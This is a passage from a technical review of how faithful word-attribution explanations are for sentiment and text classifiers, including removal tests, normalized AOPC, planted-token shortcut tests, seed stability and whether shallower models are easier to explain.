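All these methods are attempts to explain a network after training. Researchers can instead train a deep network to produce explanations. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two components to RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers. One scores the phrases in the review, and the other finds similar phrases in the training data. For a restaurant review, the explanation might be "the good soup" from the review and "great food" from the training data.

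The explanations did not reduce accuracy on SST-2, which went from 94.8% to 95.1% for RoBERTa and from 93.4% to 94.6% for XLNet. The RoBERTa gain is only about three sentences in the validation set, too few to show that the explanations improved accuracy. To see whether the phrases contained enough information to predict sentiment, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on the explanations alone. It reached 84% with the phrases from the review, compared with 81% for words chosen by attention and 90% for the full text.

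These explanations may still be unfaithful. The model predicts the label from the [CLS] vector, as an ordinary classifier does, without using the component that scores phrases. That component also averages vectors from the last layer, where each word's vector already contains information from other words. The score for "good" can therefore include the effect of a "not" outside the phrase.

A concept bottleneck avoids the first problem by making the prediction depend on named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how their company, Guide Labs, built one into Steerling-8B, a text generator with 8 billion parameters. They labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts and placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output. The score for each possible output word $y$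 is then an exact sum,

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not cover. In a sentiment classifier, the concepts might include praise for the acting, boredom and sarcasm, and a reader could remove one and see exactly how the score changed.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computation, with and without the concept module. The module made the models slightly worse, and this loss did not grow with scale. Measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. For example, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the part that the concepts did not cover. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results come from the company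 that makes the model, and the measures mostly concern the concept module, but the results are evidence against the idea that a network must be small to be explainable.

The formula for the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues covers the whole calculation, and its terms belong to individual words. In a deep network with a bottleneck, the exact sum starts only at the concepts. It leaves out all the layers between the words and the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the whole model is understandable. A concept can also contain more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, and a "praise" concept in a film classifier could similarly encode the names of popular actors.

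Their method for explaining predictions by words is easier to apply to an ordinary classifier. Steerling-8B is trained on texts with randomly masked tokens, so a text with a word masked resembles its training data. Masking random words during fine-tuning would similarly make removal tests more trustworthy for a classifier of any depth.

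## Testing attributions and comparing depths

If an attribution is faithful, removing the words it ranks highest should change the classifier's output more than removing the words it ranks lowest. The standard tests, which are based on this idea, work reasonably well for choosing between two attribution methods on one classifier. Comparing a shallow classifier with a deep one takes extra work because the scale of the test scores differs from model to model.

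### Removing words in order

DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 as part of the ERASER benchmark. Both are still in common use. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether reducing a classifier's bias affects the faithfulness of its explanations.

Edin and colleagues compute both from the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

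$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_{1:i})\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the predicted label, $N$ is the number of words, and $x\setminus r_{1:i}$ is the review without the first $i$ words in the order $r$. The curve shows the output as words are removed one by one, and the AOPC is the curve's average distance below its starting level. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from removing the highest-scored words first, and sufficiency is the AOPC from removing the lowest-scored words first.

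The one-head classifier from earlier gives "The plot was terrible" a score of −0.61, so its support for the negative label is 0.61. The table shows how far this support falls as we remove the words in order of their Shapley values for the negative label, or in order of their attention weights.

| Step | Removed, Shapley order | Fall | Removed, attention order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrible | 0.60 | The | −0.61 |
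| 2 | plot | 0.61 | terrible | 0.56 |
| 3 | was | 0.61 | plot | 0.61 |
| 4 | The | 0.61 | was | 0.61 |
| Average | | 0.61 | | 0.29 |

The Shapley order gets the highest comprehensiveness possible for this sentence. The attention order does badly because removing "The" first makes the classifier more negative. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the Shapley order scores −0.58 and the attention order 0.25. The Shapley score can be negative because support for the negative label rises from 0.61 to 2 when only "terrible" is left.

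Other tests summarise the same kind of experiment differently. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten measures of faithfulness into one notation and notes that different measures often give conflicting results. It proves that one explanation would be optimal on all ten, but only if the words can be given scores whose sums correctly order the effects of removing any group of words. No such scores exist for the four-word example. Removing "The" or "terrible" alone changes the classifier's score by about 0.6, while removing both changes it by only 0.56. The word scores in *DeepFaith* are never negative, so the sum for both words can't be lower than the score for either one.

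These tests are also somewhat circular. A computer could search directly for the removal order that scores best on comprehensiveness and present that order as an explanation. The explanation would pass the test by construction, even if the large falls in predicted probability came from the classifier's reaction to damaged text.

### Planting a rule in the training data

Removal tests have no independent record of which words matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by teaching classifiers a rule of their own. Their procedure for sentiment is:

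1. Choose a rule that uses tokens absent from the dataset, such as #0 and #1.
2. Sample some of the reviews, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label according to the rule, whatever the review says. Adding these examples makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Test both on reviews that all contain the planted tokens. The first classifier should be right nearly every time and the second only half the time.
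5. Apply each attribution method to the first classifier and check how close to the top it ranks the planted tokens.

In the simplest rule, one token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. In the last, the label depends on whether #0 or #1 comes first. Real classifiers learn similar shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignored a review's text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

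The BERT classifiers reached at least 99.7% accuracy on every planted test set, while those trained on the original data got 50%. Learning the rules lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews by only 0.6 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on IMDb. It is therefore safe to assume that the planted tokens decided the labels in the test.

The main measure is precision, the share of the top $k$ tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens that matter. If a method ranks #1 first, "dull" second and #0 sixth, its precision for the ordered pair is 50%. Another measure is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted token, which is six here.

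Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the baseline for integrated gradients and how a method reduces a gradient vector to one number could matter a great deal, though papers often treat them as minor. On one SST-2 sentence, the gradient norm scored "eastwood" highest, while gradient times input and LIME scored it lowest.

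Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A planted rule is useful for comparing depths because attributions for a shallow and a deep classifier should highlight the same tokens. A single attention head can implement even the ordered-pair rule by giving #0 and #1 opposite value effects and paying more attention to earlier positions. But Bastings and colleagues tested only BERT and an LSTM (a network that reads word by word), not transformers of several depths. A planted token is also an unusually clear signal, so a method that finds it may still fail on a review where ten mild words and a distant "not" decide the label.

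### Comparing with words that people marked

In some datasets, people have marked the words they considered important. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used three such datasets: film reviews, tweets with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, and pairs of sentences for judging whether one implies the other. They applied nine attribution methods to BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words.

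Agreement between a method's ranking of words and the words people marked was measured by average precision. Suppose people mark "not" and "good" in "not a good film", and a method ranks the words "not", "film", "good", "a". Precision at each marked word is the share of words ranked so far that people marked. It is 1 at "not" and 2/3 at "good", so the average precision is the mean of the two, or 0.83.

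The best methods agreed with people more on BERT than on the other two networks, but the CNN had the highest scores for seven of the nine methods in a removal test similar to comprehensiveness. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties. The higher agreement on BERT may simply reflect its accuracy, since its F1 score on film reviews was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the CNN.

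Atanasova and colleagues suggest that attribution methods work better on the CNN because it is simple and has fewer neurons, which would support the idea that small models are easier to explain. The difference could also come from how their CNN processes text. It keeps only the strongest match for each pattern, so its predictions may depend on fewer words. Removing those words would then cause a large, early fall in performance, even if the methods described both networks equally well.

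### Changing the random seed

Two classifiers can have the same design, training data and accuracy but different random starting weights. If their attributions differ, an explanation describes one training run more than the task. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested for such differences in BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled six-layer versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa.

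They trained each classifier twice and took the top quarter of each review's tokens from each run. The table shows the Jaccard similarity of the two sets (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) as a percentage.

| Dataset and method | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, gradient norm | 63 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SST-2, integrated gradients | 53 | 71 | 37 | 50 |
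| SST-2, KernelSHAP | 63 | 66 | 65 | 62 |
| IMDb, gradient norm | 72 | 78 | 47 | 72 |
| IMDb, integrated gradients | 65 | 82 | 36 | 68 |
| IMDb, KernelSHAP | 68 | 75 | 50 | 67 |

Choosing the top words at random would give a similarity of about 14%. A similarity of 53% means that the two runs share roughly 69% of their top words, and 71% means that they share 83%. The two runs' labels matched for at least 93% of the inputs in these datasets, and Zafar and colleagues compared attributions only where the labels matched.

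Some of the best results for shallow classifiers on real sentiment data come from DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Across four datasets and four methods, DistilBERT was more stable than BERT in all 16 comparisons, and DistilRoBERTa was more stable than RoBERTa in 12 of 16. The accuracies were also close, with 87% for BERT and 88% for DistilBERT on SST-2.

The experiment trained each model only twice, and both runs started from the same pre-trained network. Only the classification layers had new random weights, and training adjusted at most the last two transformer layers. The results therefore do not show how attributions vary when the whole network starts from random weights. Distillation, rather than depth, could also explain differences between the models.

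As a control, Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose classification layers had random weights. For gradient norms, averaged over all models and datasets, the trained classifier's top words overlapped about as much with the random copy's (69%) as with the second trained classifier's (68%). In nine of 12 cases, DistilBERT's gradient-based attributions overlapped more with its random copy's than BERT's did with its own random copy's. Part of DistilBERT's stability therefore seems to come from the pre-trained network, regardless of the sentiment rule the classifier has learned.

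KernelSHAP distinguished trained classifiers from the random copy much better. The average overlap was 65% between trained classifiers and 29% with the random copy. DistilBERT was still more stable than BERT by this method, but only by 3 to 7 points.

The more stable attributions were not consistently more faithful. Zafar and colleagues also measured the percentage of tokens they had to replace, starting with the highest-ranked, before the label changed. With KernelSHAP on SST-2, this was 22% for BERT and 30% for DistilBERT, so the deeper model's attributions were more faithful. The percentages were nearly equal on IMDb, at 10% for BERT and 11% for DistilBERT. On financial headlines, DistilBERT did better, with 52% against BERT's 60%.

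### Perfect explanations with different scores

Unfortunately, even these removal results are hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two linear models, each with four features that are either 0 or 1:

$$f_1(x)=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x)=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

When all features are 1, both models output 1, and the weights are perfect attributions. Removing the features of $f_1$ from the largest weight down lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. The second model scores better on both measures only because its weight is concentrated on fewer features.

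Comparing raw comprehensiveness scores can favour the model with the worse explanation. If a method wrongly ranks $x_4$ above $x_3$ for $f_2$, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1, and comprehensiveness is 0.775, which is still higher than the score for the perfect explanation of $f_1$.

Interactions also change the scale. Edin and colleagues replace the sums with two models that group the features into pairs, with a value of 0.7 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. The OR model adds a pair's value if at least one of its features is present, and the AND model adds it only if both are.

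The OR model resembles a classifier applied to a review that makes the same point twice, since removing one of two matching features has no effect. The AND model resembles a classifier that responds to phrases, where removing either word destroys the effect. Across all orders of removal, comprehensiveness is at most 0.60 for the OR model and at least 0.65 for the AND model, so even the worst explanation of the AND model scores higher than the best explanation of the OR model.

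A deeper classifier might rely on more words than a shallow one, or combine words into phrases that lose their effect when one word is missing. Either difference would change its comprehensiveness score without making its explanations more or less faithful.

A classifier's label for a blank text can have a similar effect. If the classifier gives a text of only [MASK] tokens a 90% probability of being negative, a negative review will also end up near 90% once all its words are masked, whatever the order. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) suspect a similar effect when models classify sentence pairs, because a neutral pair often stays neutral after words are removed.

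### Scaling by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues correct for these differences by finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of removal could give for the same model and text. The normalized score is

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{high}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. (The printed formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative.) The perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, and the wrong explanation of $f_2$ gets 0.77 for comprehensiveness.

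For "The plot was terrible", the limits are −0.58 and 0.61. Attention gets a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.62 that random orders would average. Its normalized sufficiency of 0.70 is worse than random. A random ranking is therefore still a useful baseline after normalization.

Trying all orders is impractical for most texts, since even 12 words can be removed in 479 million orders. The output depends only on which words are missing, so storing results would reduce this to 4,096 model runs, but that number doubles with every extra word. Edin and colleagues use beam search instead. It tries every word as the first removal, keeps the best few partial orders, extends each with every remaining word, and repeats until no words are left. They run one search for the upper limit and another for the lower.

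A search that keeps $B$ partial orders at each step runs the classifier about $BN^2$ times for an $N$-word text. Keeping five was enough for the sentiment datasets, so a 19-word sentence takes about 1,800 runs and a 132-word review about 87,000. With BERT on an A100 graphics card, the search took around one minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token one. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so one search can serve every method tested on the same model and text.

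On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be near the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

The next table shows the agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, between rankings before and after normalization. "Models" means the ranking of models for a given attribution method, and "methods" means the ranking of methods for a given model.

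| Dataset | Models, compr. | Models, suff. | Methods, compr. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization hardly changes which method looks best on a given model, so the earlier comparisons of methods on BERT mostly still hold. It matters more for comparing models, especially on sufficiency, where a τ of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the pairs of models switch order. For comprehensiveness on sentiment, only about one pair in 20 switches order, a smaller effect than Edin and colleagues suggest by calling it radical. Sufficiency on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another, is an exception to their general pattern because the ranking of models did not change.

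Newer evaluations, such as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), report normalized scores alongside ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in this case for six language models. But normalization does not fix the problem of unnatural text. GPT-2 has no [MASK] token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with end-of-text tokens and found that the model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar. They suspect that these tokens disturb the model wherever they appear, so that it hardly matters which words are replaced.

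### What the measurements show about depth

After normalization, large differences remained between models of equal depth. Edin and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDb reviews and tested them on longer Yelp reviews. DecompX, the best method in this test, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Every other method also did substantially better on BERT. Both models have twelve layers, so something other than depth must explain the difference.

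Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's computation fits the methods' assumptions less well, for example because its words act less independently, but they did not test this. Each model was also trained only once and tested on reviews of a different kind from its training data. Because two such models differed by 0.31, a difference between one shallow and one deep classifier would be weak evidence about depth.

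They included DistilBERT alongside BERT only for judging sentence pairs in SNLI and sorting AG-News articles by topic. They plot the scores without listing them and do not discuss depth. On AG-News, normalization changed the ranking of the three models so much that raw comprehensiveness would be a poor guide to which has the most faithful explanations. The search for the limits needed 1,000 partial orders at each step on AG-News, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the label changed.

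Heyen and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They used LIME to explain four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT. The small and base versions both use 768-number vectors and 12 heads per layer, but small has six layers and base has twelve. The table shows raw comprehensiveness on 100 texts per task, with standard errors in brackets. MNLI and e-SNLI ask whether one sentence implies another, and CoS-e consists of common-sense questions.

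| Task | Six layers | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.817 (0.022) | 0.796 (0.027) |
| e-SNLI | 0.724 (0.026) | 0.764 (0.025) |
| CoS-e | 0.316 (0.019) | 0.356 (0.020) |

The deeper model scored higher on two tasks and lower on one, but none of the differences was large compared with its uncertainty. The overlap with words people marked was also nearly the same for both models, at 0.259 and 0.254 on e-SNLI, and 0.231 and 0.235 on CoS-e.

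Heyen and colleagues report that comprehensiveness generally rose with model size, based on a 24-layer model scoring highest on all three tasks. That model is also wider, and the scores are not normalized, so the rise may not mean that its explanations are more faithful. The paper also argues that overlap with the words people marked should have improved with accuracy, and that the lack of improvement suggests a mismatch between LIME and the models. That does not follow, since a model can become more accurate by using words that people did not mark.

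On MNLI, 100 LIME explanations took 2 minutes 40 seconds for the six-layer model and twice as long for the twelve-layer one. With the shallower model, researchers can draw twice as many samples in the same time, which can make LIME's scores less noisy.

### Explaining a large model with a small one

DistilBERT is easier to examine than BERT because it is smaller, but an explanation of its prediction may not apply to BERT. Although DistilBERT learned to reproduce BERT's outputs, two models can produce the same output in different ways. For example, the linear models $f_1$ and $f_2$ both output 1 when all their features are present, yet their attributions have a correlation of −0.58.

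In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well one language model can stand in for another. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the models' scores for "true" over "false". They then removed one sentence or word at a time and did the same for the resulting changes in score.

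| What they compared | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores for the answer | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing a word | 0.168 |

The models agreed more on answers than on reasons, and least on the importance of single words, which is what most sentiment attributions show. Across all the tasks, agreement on answers was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. (Because the measure is squared, exactly opposite attributions would count as perfect agreement, so the figures may flatter some pairs.)

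Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because two models that both separate true from false have a high correlation even if their confidence varies independently among questions with the same correct answer. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the correlations were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for sentences. Among "false" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models got right, agreement on reasons was higher than agreement on answers. A sentiment study could make the same mistake by pooling positive and negative reviews when correlating scores.

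The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, was a poor substitute for every other model, including larger Qwens. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwens agreed with each other much better, at 0.795 for answers and 0.561 for sentences. Because these models differ in both width and depth, the results do not show which of the two makes a small model a poor substitute.

Attention was also a misleading way to compare models. Average attention to sentences had a median squared correlation of 0.904 across models, and even the smallest Qwen attended to the same parts of the text as the others. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's removal effects, with a median of 0.002. Similar attention maps in a shallow and a deep classifier are therefore not evidence that both use the same words.

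A small model can still help in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for random guessing. On the other prompts it was right only 47% of the time. Picking prompts where Qwen was confident did not help.

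For sentiment, this suggests that analyzing DistilBERT might correctly identify the word that decides BERT's prediction for "The plot was terrible", but be less reliable for a mixed review. Both models are freely available, so this is easy to check by removing the suspected words from BERT's input as well. DistilBERT can save time by narrowing down the candidates, but the final test should use the model that made the prediction.

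### A controlled comparison

A study of whether depth itself makes a sentiment classifier harder to explain could proceed as follows.

1. **Build matched models.** Pre-train one transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, one with 6 layers of 12 and one with 6 layers of 24, all with the same width, data and training objective. The two shallow models separate the effect of depth from that of the total number of heads, which a simple cut from twelve layers to six would also halve. None should learn from another's outputs.
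2. **Use several seeds.** Train each design at least five times, with new random weights for the whole network, including pre-training. If that is too expensive, repeat only the fine-tuning and limit the conclusions accordingly.
3. **Match accuracy.** Fine-tune all the models on the same reviews, with some words masked at random. Stop training at similar accuracy, and compare explanations only for reviews that the models label in the same way.
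4. **Plant rules in a separate copy of the data.** Check that every model has learned them, then measure how often each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.
5. **Measure normalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** Use at least one gradient or relevance method and one removal method, along with random rankings. Report positive and negative reviews separately, and also separate out reviews with negation.
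6. **Measure stability.** Compare the top words between seeds of the same design, and compare each trained model with a copy whose classification layers are random.
7. **Report how many words each model uses.** Edin and colleagues recommend entropy for this. The perfect attributions of $f_1$ have the same entropy as 3.6 equally important features, and those of $f_2$ the same as 2.2.
8. **State the assumptions.** Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The most important choices here are what replaces a missing word, which baseline the gradients start from and how relevance passes through each layer.

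The sample has to be much larger than the 100 texts Heyen and colleagues used. Their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.035 in the difference between two models. Reducing it to 0.01 would take around 1,200 texts if the errors were independent, though testing both models on the same texts should lower that number. At the speed Edin and colleagues report for BERT, finding the limits for all 872 sentences of the SST-2 validation set on 15 classifiers would take roughly ten hours on one graphics card, far less time than the pre-training.

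If the six-layer models have higher raw comprehensiveness but the same normalized scores, they probably rely on fewer words or combine them differently. That could make their explanations shorter, but not more faithful. If only the gradient and relevance methods improve, their approximations probably work better with fewer layers. An advantage that is consistent across both normalized scores and planted rules, and larger than the variation between seeds, would be good evidence that shallower classifiers are easier to explain by attribution.
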